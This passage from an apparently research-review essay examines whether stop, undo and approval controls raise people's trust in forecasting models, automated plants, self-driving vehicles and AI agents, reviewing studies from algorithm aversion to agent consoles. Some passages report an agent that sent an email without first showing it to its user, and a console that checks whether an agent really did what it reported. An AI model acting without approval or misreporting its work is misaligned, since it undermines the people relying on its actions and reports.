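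Being able to adjust the recommendations did not make participants' predictions more accurate. They changed 63 per cent of the recommendations, and the average change across all recommendations was about seven percentiles. Their average error was slightly larger than that of people who could change nothing (18.0 percentiles against 17.4). They were also more confident in their predictions (48 against 41 on a 100-point scale), though their accuracy did not justify the extra confidence.

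Sele and Chugunova also found that participants changed the least accurate recommendations less often than the rest, and made smaller changes when they did. Participants changed 60 per cent of the quarter of recommendations that were furthest from the truth, all of them off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64 per cent of the others. They had no information that the model lacked and never learned how a prediction had turned out, so it is not surprising that they were no more suspicious of large errors than of small ones.

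This bears on Ruth's chance of catching a bad order (one in two in the first section) and on the good orders she might cancel by mistake. The overall error rate is p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f, where p is the program's error rate, c is the chance that she catches an error and f is the chance that she cancels a good order. In 200 nights her program sends two bad orders and she stops one of them. If she also cancels just one of the 198 good orders, she is no better off than without the button, assuming that a missing order does as much harm as a wrong one.

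Ruth may do better than the participants in these experiments, because she may have information that the program lacks, such as news that a nearby clinic is about to close. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that large adjustments can improve forecasts when people have such information. A tight limit on changes would then keep people from making full use of it.

### How well the finding has held up

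Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the basic experiment with a new task. Their 280 participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent at a given hour, using the weather, the time and the type of day. The model was off by about 80 bicycles on average, and average demand was 190. When participants had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 51 per cent chose to use it, compared with 74 per cent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 50 bicycles.

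The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the effect was about as large as in the second original study. However, they allowed adjustments much larger than two percentiles, so the experiment confirms that an adjustable model attracts more users but leaves open whether a token adjustment would be enough.

Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether people would accept the model more readily if they understood it. Half of the participants saw graphs of how each factor affected the forecast. Of these, 64 per cent chose the model, against 60 per cent of those who saw no graphs, a difference that was not significant. If people had wanted control mainly because they did not understand the model, the graphs might have been expected to help more. But the researchers did not check whether anyone studied the graphs, and they calculate that detecting an effect as small as the one the graphs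 appeared to have on accuracy would have required well over a thousand participants.

Their results are more favorable to human adjustments than Sele and Chugunova's. Of the 280 participants, 68 beat the model, and all but one of those had seen its forecasts. Some people can evidently improve on a model after seeing its answer, although most of the changes participants made increased the error.

Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, had more trouble reproducing the original result. In experiments on Mechanical Turk and Prolific, another website that recruits participants, they only partly confirmed that people accept a model more readily when they control what happens to its predictions. They note that such results are hard to reproduce. The finding is therefore less consistent than the large differences in the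 original studies might suggest.

They also studied control over the process, meaning a say in how the model is built. Letting people choose the algorithm that would train the model reduced their aversion to it, but letting them change the information it used did not. People who had control over both the process and the outcome were not detectably more accepting than people who had only one of them. This looks like the same insensitivity to additional control as in the two-percentile experiment.

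Changing the model's inputs did not help in the way that choosing an algorithm did, which suggests that people want more than influence over the forecasts. Perhaps they cannot easily tell what changing an input will do, whereas choosing an algorithm feels like a real decision. However, Nguyen cites a 2021 study by Kawaguchi in which workers were more willing to trust an algorithm's advice when it took their own forecasts into account. A worker who supplies a forecast can see exactly what they have contributed, which may matter more than how much it changes the result.

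### Control against better results

In most of these experiments, people give up nothing to be able to change a model's answers. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, asked what people would give up for that option. They ran three conjoint experiments with about 210 people each. In a conjoint experiment, people compare two options that differ in several respects, so that researchers can estimate how much each respect matters. Here, participants chose between an algorithm and a human expert. Either one might decide for them or leave them the final say, and might offer better or worse results.

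In the first experiment, participants imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income, for an expected profit of either 3 or 21 per cent. They marked their preference on a seven-point scale, where seven meant they would definitely choose the algorithm. Having the final say over the algorithm's decision raised the average by half a point, from 3.49 to 3.99. The higher profit had a much larger effect, raising it by 2.4 points.

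The second experiment used real money and a button much like Ruth's. Participants had £1 to invest, and those who picked an adviser that left them the final say could then press "BUY!" or "ABORT!". Here control had no significant effect on participants' preference for either the algorithm or the expert, while expected profit mattered almost as much as before. Schaap and colleagues conclude that control is unimportant to people when they have something real at stake.

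That conclusion is too strong. Participants risked real money, but it was only a pound that the researchers had just given them, so they had little reason to want a way out. The imaginary investors in the first experiment risked a tenth of their income every month. The study was also too small to reliably detect effects below medium size, so it could easily have missed one as small as that in the first experiment.

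The third experiment, on dating, gave the opposite result. Participants imagined that an algorithm or an expert would pick a romantic partner for them with 75 or 95 per cent accuracy. Having the final say over the algorithm's choice moved their preference by 1.7 points, while the higher accuracy moved it by 1.3. Schaap and colleagues suggest that control matters more where people lack a clear standard for a good result, such as an investor's profit, and where the decision concerns their identity, as the choice of a partner does.

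The importance of control relative to results in these experiments depends partly on the numbers the researchers chose. They compared profits of 3 and 21 per cent, a sevenfold difference, and comparing 9 with 11 per cent would probably have made control look more important. The contrast between investing and dating has the same weakness, because the experiments offered different benefits. Still, the effect of control was several times larger in dating than in either investment experiment, and the choice of benefits alone is unlikely to explain that.

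### An option that people meant to use

The forecasting experiments provide limited evidence about an unused override. In the first two of Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, participants chose the model before they had changed any forecasts, so the prospect of being able to change them must have been enough to explain their choice. But these participants had every reason to expect that they would use the option, and they did.

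In the second study, participants who chose the model changed its forecasts by an average of 5.00 percentiles when the limit was ten, 2.61 when it was five, and 1.33 when it was two. The researchers were surprised that people with tighter limits did not go closer to the maximum, since those with more room made larger changes. People seem to have used about half to two-thirds of the adjustment they were allowed. The results show that a small power to adjust forecasts is enough to make people accept a model, but these participants used that power rather than leaving it alone.

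The difference may be important if the appeal is in taking part. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that adjusting a forecast can make people feel that the final decision is theirs. A participant who changes 62 to 64 has contributed to the answer, even if the change matters little. Ruth cannot get this feeling from a stop button that she never presses, because the orders are still entirely the program's. This might also help explain why the "ABORT!" button attracted nobody in particular, although the small stakes explain it just as well.

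Control may work differently when people have it before the forecast is made. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), people who can choose a forecasting model or its settings may be more satisfied and make fewer changes to the forecasts afterwards. Like Ruth with her orders, they leave the forecasts alone, but they have already used their control to choose the model or settings.

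Another supplementary study by Dietvorst and colleagues came closer to testing a rarely used override by varying how many of the forecasts people could overrule. People were again insensitive to the limit. Those who may overrule only a few forecasts have to accept the rest, so they will necessarily use the override less. Researchers could go further by charging a small fee for each change, to discourage changes, or by telling people that earlier participants had hardly ever needed to make any. If the adjustable model remained as popular then, its appeal could not depend on people's plans to adjust it.

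## Do passengers and operators trust a machine more when they can take over?

Someone running a factory or riding in an automated car has to decide whether to take over while the machine is working, and a mistake may injure them, whereas people adjusting a forecast can take their time and lose only a few cents if they adjust it badly. The first experiments on taking over from a working machine used simulated factories in which every operator could switch to manual control, so they are better evidence of when people use an override than of how having one affects trust.

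### When operators switch to manual

John Lee's *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992) reported four experiments with a simulated pasteurization plant, which operators could run by hand or leave to three automatic controllers. The operators rated how much they trusted the controllers and how confident they were of doing the job by hand.

A fault in the plant affected trust over several trials. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) describes a similar result from a 1992 paper by John Lee and Moray. Trust was lowest when a fault first appeared and then partly recovered, even if the fault continued. Perhaps the operators had learned to work around it with the manual controls. An override could sustain trust in this way, but only in people who used it.

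Trust alone did not explain when operators chose manual control. John Lee's statistical model combined trust with self-confidence and each person's general leaning towards automatic or manual control. It accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variation in how much operators used the three controllers. These figures overstate what trust and self-confidence would explain by themselves, because the model also included those personal leanings.

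According to the rule in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), people use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, and take manual control when they trust it less. Suppose Ruth, the pharmacist with the stop button, trusts her program at 7 out of 10 and her own ordering at 5. She would leave the program alone. If a strike at the wholesaler lowered her trust in the program to 4, she would cancel its order and write her own.

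The rule suggests that a seldom-used override matters most to someone like Ruth, who trusts the program a little more than herself but can imagine that changing. A pharmacist who rates her own ordering at 2 can hardly imagine preferring it to the program's, so an override matters little to her. One who rates it at 9 would order by hand from the start. Lee and Moray did not test this inference, because all their operators could switch to manual control.

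The rule treats trust and self-confidence as separate quantities. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* disputes this, since confidence usually reflects ability. A skilled operator may also notice more of the machine's mistakes, so her skill may make her trust herself more and the machine less. Whether or not the two quantities are separate, the rule gives no reason to expect people to trust the machine more because a manual switch is available.

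Muir and Moray (1996) also used a simulated plant in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*. They found that operators used the automation they trusted and did the rest of the work by hand. The operators' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced it, even one that did not affect the plant's output. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components. This suggests that Ruth could give separate answers about her program and its button.

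People may treat human partners much as they treat automation. *The dynamics of trust* compared the two in two simulated process-control experiments and found that trust was related to task sharing in both cases, though less strongly with human partners.

In all this work, researchers use the manual control to measure trust, since an operator who leaves it alone presumably trusts the machine. Miller, Johns and colleagues (2016) followed the same logic in *Behavioral Measurement of Trust in Automation*. They argued for testing trust in a simulator, where drivers feel that relying on the car wrongly could kill them. Oetermann and colleagues cite this paper to support the claim that people trust automation more when they can overrule it. But a driver's decision not to take the wheel shows only that she trusted the car. To learn whether having the wheel contributed to her trust, researchers also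 need to study drivers without one.

### Cars without a steering wheel

*Will passengers trust driverless vehicles? Removing the steering wheel and pedals* (Schaefer and Straub, 2016) appears from its title to compare trust with and without manual controls. Oetermann and colleagues cite it for the claim that an override raises trust even when nobody uses it. But they describe it in a single sentence, without the number of participants, the design, the measure of trust or how often people used the controls. The claim is therefore secondhand and should carry little weight until someone has checked it against the original results.

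Even a well-run comparison of cars with and without steering wheels would be hard to interpret, because a car without a wheel looks less familiar, and passengers may draw conclusions about its designers from the missing wheel. An experimenter could separate some of these effects by adding a third group, who know that the wheel in their car is disconnected. If that group trusted the car as much as passengers with a working wheel did, the ability to steer would not explain any extra trust in cars with wheels.

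Passengers in a study by the chip maker Intel became anxious when they saw a self-driving car's steering wheel, which they could not use, turn by itself. *To build trust in self-driving cars, communication is key, Intel says* (LAist, 2017) reports that ten people each took a ten-minute ride on a closed course in Arizona. They sat in the back, while a safety driver sat in front without touching the controls. LAist, a Los Angeles news site, took the passengers' anxiety to mean that such cars should have no ordinary controls.

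That conclusion doesn't follow, because nobody rode in a car without a wheel. The wheel was also out of the passengers' reach, so it may have reminded them of control they didn't have. Someone in the driver's seat might have found it reassuring. LAist says most people think they are good drivers, and by Lee and Moray's rule such people should be the most reluctant to give up the wheel.

Marie Waung and Pam McAuslan came closer to testing the effect of control itself. According to their university, the University of Michigan-Dearborn, they asked people to read short texts about automated vehicles. Some texts stressed research, regulation and safety standards, and others stressed how quickly manufacturers could bring the vehicles to market. The researchers also varied how much control they said people would have, then asked them how comfortable they would be riding in such a vehicle.

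People were least comfortable when they read about the rush to market and expected little control. Expecting more control offset their worry about the rush. This fits Castelfranchi and Falcone's view that control completes trust, since people could feel more comfortable without thinking better of the hurried product. The university's account doesn't include the number of participants or their scores, so we can't tell how large the effect was. The participants also only read about this control, so they could not have found out whether it was hard to use.

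Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025), in *I don't like things where I do not have control*, show that trust and taking over can be loosely connected. Their 206 participants, nearly all active drivers, imagined sitting at the wheel of an automated car on a motorway and in a suburb, in one order or the other. In each scene they chose what to do, with options ranging from letting the car continue to taking over. People who trusted the car more tended to leave more of the driving to it (correlation 0.58).

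People who trusted the car more in one setting usually trusted it more in the other. But how much of the driving they left to the car in one setting had almost no correlation with how much they left to it in the other, evidently because their choice often depended on the traffic. One participant felt safe but preferred to handle the situation personally, and another, who thought the car was doing its job, would be "happier that I can take over if necessary". These comments fit the idea that an override makes people feel better about the ride without changing their opinion of the car. They are weak evidence, though, because only 14 people chose to write any, and every participant could take over in every scene, so there was no ride without an override for comparison.

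### Stop buttons in buses and robotaxis

Passengers in a driverless shuttle may have no control beyond a stop button. Safe-D (2020), an American university centre for transport safety research, attributed low trust in highly automated vehicles partly to passengers' lack of an effective way to control the vehicle if it fails, especially in public transport and shared rides.

However, wanting control differs from distrusting the machine. *Acceptance of Driverless Vehicles* (Nordhoff, de Winter and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 7,755 people in 116 countries about electric shuttles without a steering wheel or pedals. On average, respondents agreed that they would enjoy a ride (4.90 on a scale of one to six). Their answers about trust tended to go together with their answers about usefulness, pleasure and the intention to use the shuttle, while answers about the wish for manual control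 formed a separate group. The analysis excluded a question about whether a stop button would make a shuttle attractive, because respondents had answered it by ticking boxes instead of choosing a point on a scale.

*I'm curious, I'm open to it, I test it, I trust it!* (Zoellick, Kluy and colleagues, 2021) reports on focus groups in Berlin with 21 people who worked or studied at a university hospital that was about to introduce four automated buses. Two of the women reacted in opposite ways to the emergency button. One asked whether a passenger could stop the bus if a cat ran in front of it. She was greatly comforted to hear that this was possible, and said she would look for the button as soon as she got on. The other had been happy to ride until she learned about the button. She worried that anyone who was frightened or had a grievance could press it, and said that in that case she would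 not ride.

Her objection is reasonable. Suppose eight passengers share a bus and each has a one in 200 chance of stopping it needlessly on a given trip. If they act independently, this will happen on about one trip in 25. A stop button in a private car gives the owner more control, but on a shared bus it also makes each passenger's trip depend on the judgement of seven strangers.

Even the woman who wanted the button said she would try the bus without it. The button seems to have affected how she expected to feel more than whether she would ride. Zoellick and colleagues noticed that participants spoke of control as something that increases trust, whereas theories of trust usually treat the two as opposites. The researchers suggest that people who say "trust" in such conversations may mean a feeling of comfort. One man put the chance that the technology would succeed at 99.8 per cent and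 still feared a malfunction, so a button might have calmed him but could hardly have raised his estimate.

In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 29, who had ridden in commercial robotaxis, and took 22 rides themselves. Some users were anxious about having less control. Others thought robotaxis were safer than human drivers because they drive cautiously and obey the law. Users also wanted better support in emergencies, including a physical button that would work without a network connection. This is a request for actual control, since an on-screen button that relies on a remote server may fail when a passenger needs it.

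Users also listed a greater sense of agency as an advantage of robotaxis. They described feeling free and feeling that the space was theirs, which the absence of a driver presumably made easier. Passengers can therefore feel more in control of the journey without having any more control over the driving. A questionnaire with only the question "Did you feel in control?" would not distinguish between these two kinds of control.

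Deng and He also describe a study by Liu and colleagues, which found that control over the ride mattered more to passengers at night and comfort inside the vehicle mattered more by day. This agrees with Miller's minimax hypothesis from the stress research, which says that an option helps most when people fear something bad. In earlier research, passengers took rides with a hidden human driver, and the researchers recommended an emergency stop or an easy way out of the vehicle. These studies give good reasons to install a button, but they do not show that passengers with one would trust the vehicle more.

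### Robots that do more of the work

In an experiment reported in *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (2024), people trusted a remotely operated robot more when they had less control over it. The 24 participants guided the robot along a set path, and it did more of the steering in some rounds than in others. The result was the same whether trust was measured with a detailed questionnaire or a single question. Participants also trusted the robot less when they struggled to follow the path accurately.

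This is probably because the robot's help made the task go better, and people credited the robot. Muir and Moray's operators also based their trust mainly on the machine's competence. The result does not contradict the claim about overrides, because a person can hand over most of the steering and still keep a stop button. But it does mean that giving people more control is a poor way to build trust if they have to do work that the machine does better.

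People also differ in how they respond to having control. Those with an internal locus of control believe that what happens to them depends mostly on their own actions. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021), operators could change how independently a robot worked. When only the operator could make this change, people with the most internal locus of control trusted the robot least. When the robot could also make it, the researchers found no such relationship.

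People who dislike giving up control may never have seen what the robot could do, because they never let it work alone. If so, an override can prevent trust from forming, since a person who keeps stepping in learns little about the machine. But the evidence is only a correlation that appears in one condition and not in another, and the difference between conditions may be due to chance. An emergency stop should cause less of this problem, because people who don't use it see the machine work.

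### Taking over too late

Even if an override makes people more trusting, it may not make them safer. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then ask those same people to watch the machine and step in when it fails. Operators lose their manual skills through lack of practice, yet they must take over when something has gone wrong and the job demands the most skill. Better automation gives them even less practice, so the less often people use an override, the less prepared they are to use it well.

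Trust makes this worse by reducing attention. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more, and in John Lee's fourth experiment, operators checked the automation they distrusted more often. Ruth, for example, might at first read every order and stop half of the bad ones. After three quiet months, she might read only one order in five and so stop only one bad order in ten. Bad orders would then reach her shop on about one night in 111, up from one in 200. If she relaxed because she had the button, having it made it less useful to her.

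Ruth at least has until the order leaves to step in. A driver who has stopped watching the road must first work out where the other cars are and what they are about to do, which researchers call regaining situation awareness. Lee and See mention an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and did not intervene as it flew them into a crash. The pilots had working controls and years of training that few motorists can match.

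Drivers react quickly when the warning is urgent. In one test of an automated car, they took 2.3 seconds on average to respond to an alert to take over at once, and 2.1 seconds when there was also a danger outside. With a series of milder warnings they took 17 seconds, perhaps partly because the first warning in the series came with a countdown. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 64 metres in 2.3 seconds and 470 metres in 17. These times measure only how quickly drivers respond, and a driver who takes the wheel within two seconds may still swerve into a car she hasn't seen.

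Some manufacturers have considered skipping Level 3 automation, in which the car drives itself but the driver must take over in an emergency. Shan Bao, who studies automated vehicles at UM-Dearborn, says that drivers may be too slow to take over after not paying attention for a long time. According to the university's article, consumers may put the most trust in a kind of car that manufacturers are reluctant to sell for safety reasons.

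Another response is to keep people involved before anything goes wrong. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels of automation, in which a person and a computer share a task so that the person still knows what is happening when the automation fails. Sharing the task takes away some of the convenience that people buy automation for.

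Oetermann and colleagues propose "indirect guidance", in which passengers would influence how the car drives without taking over. This could restore a feeling of control without a hurried handover. But if the car has to carry out their requests, indirect guidance offers little protection when the car has misread the road. An independent stop button would help in some of those cases, although a passenger who stops a robotaxi in the fast lane may be in more danger than before.

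## Does a stop or undo control raise trust in AI agents and assistants?

People who supervise an AI agent can reverse much of what it does in software, for example by restoring a file or deleting a calendar entry, whereas a driver who takes the wheel too late cannot undo a collision. An override for an agent can therefore be an undo button as well as a stop button. It can also be a rule that the agent must ask before it acts.

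### A console with an undo button

Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, built a console called TaskVM for supervising agents that operate ordinary applications by clicking and typing. For each item in a task, the console shows the value the user wants, the value the application now displays, and whether the agent must leave it alone. Someone postponing a project briefing can change the date and protect a flight booking. Users can also pause the agent, edit the goal midway, set checkpoints and roll the task back to an earlier state, as far as the applications allow.

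The researchers compared this console with a chat window, in which people watched the agent's screen and typed instructions to it. Thirty-seven people, mostly students and researchers, did three short tasks with each interface. Nineteen started with the console and 18 with the chat window. In one task, the agent had to "like" a post about an overtime meeting, and the experimenter then said it should be a different post. In another, the agent sent someone a message about a weekly meeting, and the experimenter asked participants to undo this, although nobody could unsend the message.

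In these sessions, Yang and colleagues replayed a recording of an agent's work rather than running a live AI model, so participants saw the same steps and errors with either interface. When someone intervened, the software matched the intervention to one of several scripted continuations. The two interfaces therefore differed much like the shops of Ruth, the pharmacist with the stop button, and Daniel, whose program makes the same choices but has no stop button.

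After using each interface, participants rated two statements, "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system", on a seven-point scale. Trust averaged 5.54 with the console and 4.36 with the chat window. Twenty-one people trusted the console more, seven trusted the chat window more, and the rest gave both the same score.

The researchers measured perceived recovery control with four statements about influencing, stopping and correcting the system. The average was 5.56 with the console and 4.63 with chat. The statement about knowing how to stop or redirect the system showed the largest difference (5.68 against 4.43).

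Yang and colleagues tested many measures without adjusting their p-values, which makes a false positive more likely. The Bonferroni correction, a strict adjustment, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Applying it to the six main questionnaire scales would give p-values of 0.018 for trust and 0.03 for recovery control, both still below the usual limit of 0.05. The p-value for satisfaction with the system's support would rise from 0.022 to 0.13, which is not significant. The difference in trust is therefore probably real, though it was measured with two questions in a fairly small group.

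### Did the console give people more actual control?

The researchers also scored whether participants' interventions had the intended result. With each interface, 12 of 35 interventions (34.3 per cent) had succeeded at the point of intervention, and 18 of 35 (51.4 per cent) had succeeded by the end of the task. If we take these figures at face value, the console raised perceived control and trust without raising actual control. People using it mostly agreed that they could correct the system, but almost half of their scored interventions had still failed by the end of the task.

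The individual results, however, are very strange. By the end of the task, 18 people had succeeded only with the console, 18 had succeeded only with chat, one had succeeded with neither, and nobody had succeeded with both. If success with one interface were unrelated to success with the other, the chance of no overlap would be about one in a billion. Yang and colleagues conclude that success depended on how each person intervened, but in that case the more skilful people should have tended to succeed with both.

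It seems more likely that the way the researchers assigned or scored the tasks tied success with one interface to failure with the other, so the equal success rates are poor evidence that the two interfaces gave people equal control.

An automated test without human participants suggests that the console can offer some control that a chat window lacks. A live model worked through 36 tasks, some of which included a scripted interruption. The system with the console met every requirement in 21 tasks, compared with 18 for an agent corrected by chat. When a task called for a rollback, the console restored the earlier state in four of six trials, while the chat agent did so in none of three. The console's pause function worked in all 36 tasks.

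These numbers are too small to establish how reliable the rollback is, but they show that it can fail. A user who trusted the agent more because she assumed she could always undo its work would be trusting it too much. The extra checking also made the system with the console take about 2.2 times as long.

### Which part of the console did people trust?

The console differed from the chat window in more than its override. It also showed people the state of each item, the agent's progress, and the result of a separate AI process that checked fresh screenshots to see whether the agent had done what it reported. Any of these displays could raise a person's trust in the agent, even if that person never used the rollback button. People also found the console less physically demanding (18 on a 100-point scale, against 31 for the chat window), perhaps because they had to type less. To isolate the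 effect of the override, the researchers would have to compare the full console with one that had the same displays but no pause or rollback.

Participants may also have rated the elaborate console generously to be helpful. They tried it in the same session as a plain chat window, so they could easily have guessed that it was the one the researchers had built.

Even if the override did raise the trust scores, it may not have raised trust in the agent. All participants saw the same recorded agent, so those with the console had no reason to think it was more competent. But they rated statements about "the system", and could reasonably have counted the screenshot checks and the rollback as part of it. Their higher scores may reflect what Castelfranchi and Falcone call global trust, which includes trust in the safeguards.

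Yang and colleagues also asked participants, during some tasks, what the agent had changed and how confident they were of their answers. Confidence was about 70 per cent with both interfaces. With the console, 57 per cent of those who gave a confidence rating got every question right, compared with 45 per cent with chat. The console may have brought people's confidence closer to what they knew, but only eight people answered such questions with both interfaces, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

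### The people who never rolled back

Eleven people used the rollback a total of 17 times with the console. Two people used it a total of four times with chat, where they had to ask for it in words. Thirteen of the 17 console rollbacks happened outside the two tasks in which the experimenter asked for an undo, so some people evidently wanted the function for their own reasons.

The other 26 people had a rollback button and never pressed it, so they resemble Ruth. If they too trusted the console more than the chat window, that would be some evidence that an unused override raises trust. Everyone used both interfaces, so the researchers could compare the two ratings each of these people gave, and differences in how trusting people are by nature would not distort the result.

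Such an analysis would still have a weakness, since people whose session with the console happened to go well may have had no need for the rollback. All 26 participants also had practice controlling the agent, because every task required them to pause it, edit its goal or otherwise intervene. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when people have an override but never use it.

### Tasks of their own

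In a later stage of the study, which was closer to ordinary use, 14 of the 37 participants returned to try the console with a live model and their own tasks, such as sending messages or finding videos. One asked the agent to find a video about a game and like it, and the agent finished without any intervention. Another asked the agent midway through a task to also find out whether a colleague could work overtime, and was delighted when it did so after completing the original task.

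Four other people said the agent itself had failed, for example by posting the same comment repeatedly, and three were frustrated that the simulated applications did not have the videos they wanted. Nobody complained of losing control of the task.

This stage adds little to the evidence about trust, because Yang and colleagues did not measure trust and nobody used a chat window for comparison. The returning participants were also unusually favourable towards the console. In the first stage, it had reduced their workload by about 25 points on a 100-point scale, but had made no difference on average for those who did not return.

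Two of the returning participants asked for the system to set checkpoints automatically, one of them so that they could roll back at any time. They evidently liked having a way to back out if they needed it. But people can want this because they do not trust the agent, and a study of students who had no way to back out suggests that this is common.

### Wanting to be asked first

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's computer and can read and write files and send messages, for five everyday tasks. All the students had used chatbots, but none had used an agent like this. After each task, they rated it on several five-point scales.

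| Task | How well it went | Trust | Wish to approve actions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email stood out because OpenClaw sent it without showing it to the student first. All 20 students named this as a risk. One acknowledged telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have waited for a person to read it. At the end of the session, the students rated the statement that they would prefer to approve important actions 4.60 out of 5 on average. Only the statement that the agent had potential for normal users scored higher, at 4.70. When the researchers asked which safeguards they wanted,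 15 students chose better previews and 13 chose stronger requests for confirmation.

Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction "delegation regret", which is regret that an agent did something its user had not authorized, even if it did it well. They suggest that the email provoked this regret because nobody could take it back and someone else would see it. High stakes alone do not seem to have been enough to provoke it. Submitting the wrong version of an assignment could lower a student's mark, but in that case the agent only recommended a file, which the student could check before submitting it.

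This explanation is plausible, but the email task was also the one students thought had gone worst. The agent wrote a mediocre email, which might have lowered their trust even if it hadn't sent it. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, with the email second, so inexperience may explain some of the low trust. But a poor email would not so easily explain why students wanted to approve this action much more than any other, and their written comments were mostly about the missing preview.

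These results show that people want to approve some of what an agent does, but not that they would trust the agent more if they could, because none of the students used a version that asked for approval first. If anything, less trust went with wanting more control, since the students most wanted approval for the task on which they trusted the agent least. Ruth might likewise insist on a stop button because she distrusts her program, and still distrust it after she got one.

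An approval step might raise these students' trust in the agent's handling of email to the level of the other tasks. Or they might trust it no more than before but let it write more emails, because they would read each one. The second outcome is what Mayer and colleagues call cooperation without trust, and it would still make the agent more useful. Pochampally and colleagues propose an experiment that would help show which effect occurs, with different groups using versions that require different amounts of confirmation.

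### What correcting a system does to trust

People who use an override usually do so because they have noticed a mistake, and noticing mistakes tends to lower trust. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) tested this with a simulated program that looked for objects in images. People who gave the program feedback trusted it less and thought it less accurate than people who did not, even when it became more accurate afterwards.

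Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan later extended this work in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026). In the first experiment, 107 people checked a program that was supposed to draw boxes around human faces. They saw three rounds of 30 images, and the program got six wrong in each round. Half of the participants only marked each result as right or wrong, while the others also deleted wrong boxes and drew new ones.

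The people who redrew the boxes were more likely to think that the program had got worse over time, although its accuracy stayed at 80 per cent. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that correcting an error takes time and so makes the error easier to remember. Something similar could happen to Ruth if she started using her button. Her program sends three or four bad orders a year, and she would cancel about two of them. She would probably remember those two nights much better than the 361 or so on which the program ordered correctly.

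But the experiment does not confirm that correcting errors lowers trust. Honeycutt and colleagues write in their summary that correcting errors lowered trust, but their analysis found no significant difference in trust between the two groups. The experiment is also not an independent check on the original study, because two of its four groups consist of participants from 2020. The evidence for this effect therefore comes mainly from the original study.

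In one part of the new experiment, the researchers told half of the participants that the program would learn from their feedback between rounds, and made them wait 45 seconds while it supposedly did so. The program never changed. On average, these participants leaned towards believing that it was using their feedback correctly, but they neither trusted it more nor thought it more accurate than participants who knew that their answers would only go to the researchers. So believing that one can influence a system does not reliably raise trust in it, though with so few participants the experiment could have missed a small effect.

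The other two experiments used a program that decided whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook and listed the five words that had most influenced its decision. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the program's decision and rated its words, and some also chose better words. Trust did not differ significantly between these groups, either among 144 online workers or among 94 students. In every group, people came to think the program was becoming more accurate, although it still got one passage in five wrong.

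Honeycutt and colleagues explain the contrast by the kind of correction involved. A box either contains a face or it doesn't, so redrawing it means correcting the program's mistake. People can reasonably disagree about which five words matter most, so choosing them may feel more like teaching the program their own judgment. This would fit an earlier study they cite, in which people who could adjust a program that recommended citations judged the same recommendations to be more relevant.

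The experiments did not test this idea directly, though it is reasonable. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks also differed in other ways. For instance, unlike the face program, the textbook program gave reasons for its decisions, which may make mistakes easier to forgive. A better test would keep the task the same and vary only whether the corrections had a single right answer.

The 2020 result need not conflict with the console experiment, in which people intervened in every task and trusted the console more. Yang and colleagues compared two ways of intervening, and did not compare intervening with leaving the agent alone. The main event in each of their tasks was also a new instruction or a change in the outside world, and redirecting an agent for either reason does not imply that it has failed.

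Neither study let people leave the system alone. The people checking faces had to give feedback on every image, whereas Ruth can decide whether an order is worth stopping. If trust falls because people spend time on mistakes, a rarely used override should reduce it only a little.

### Interruptions and automatic approval

Companies that run agents can see how millions of people use such controls outside the artificial setting of an experiment. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws partly on data from Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. By default, users have to approve each action, but they can choose to approve everything automatically. According to jc-aiwiki, an online summary of the findings, people with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20 per cent of the time, compared with over 40 per cent for people with 750 or more.

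Anthropic's researchers thought that the gradual change suggested "a steady accumulation of trust", and Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* has the same interpretation in its title. But in the copy of their text in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the researchers also cautioned that, because manual approval is the default, some of the change may come from people who wanted the agent to have more independence all along and only later adjusted the settings.

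Some of the rise may also come from people giving up on the agent. Anthropic based the comparison on users who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions was a very keen user who had averaged about five a day. As an invented example, suppose that 20 out of 100 new users approve everything and 80 approve each action by hand. If ten of the first group and 15 of the second are still using the agent months later, the share who approve everything will have risen from 20 to 40 per cent without anyone changing their habits or opinion.

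Users may also turn on automatic approval because they are tired of interruptions, in which case they may trust the agent no more than before. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approved 93 per cent of the agent's requests, but that figure doesn't show whether they read the requests and refused the harmful ones or clicked "yes" without reading. The programmer Simon Willison argues that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them safe.

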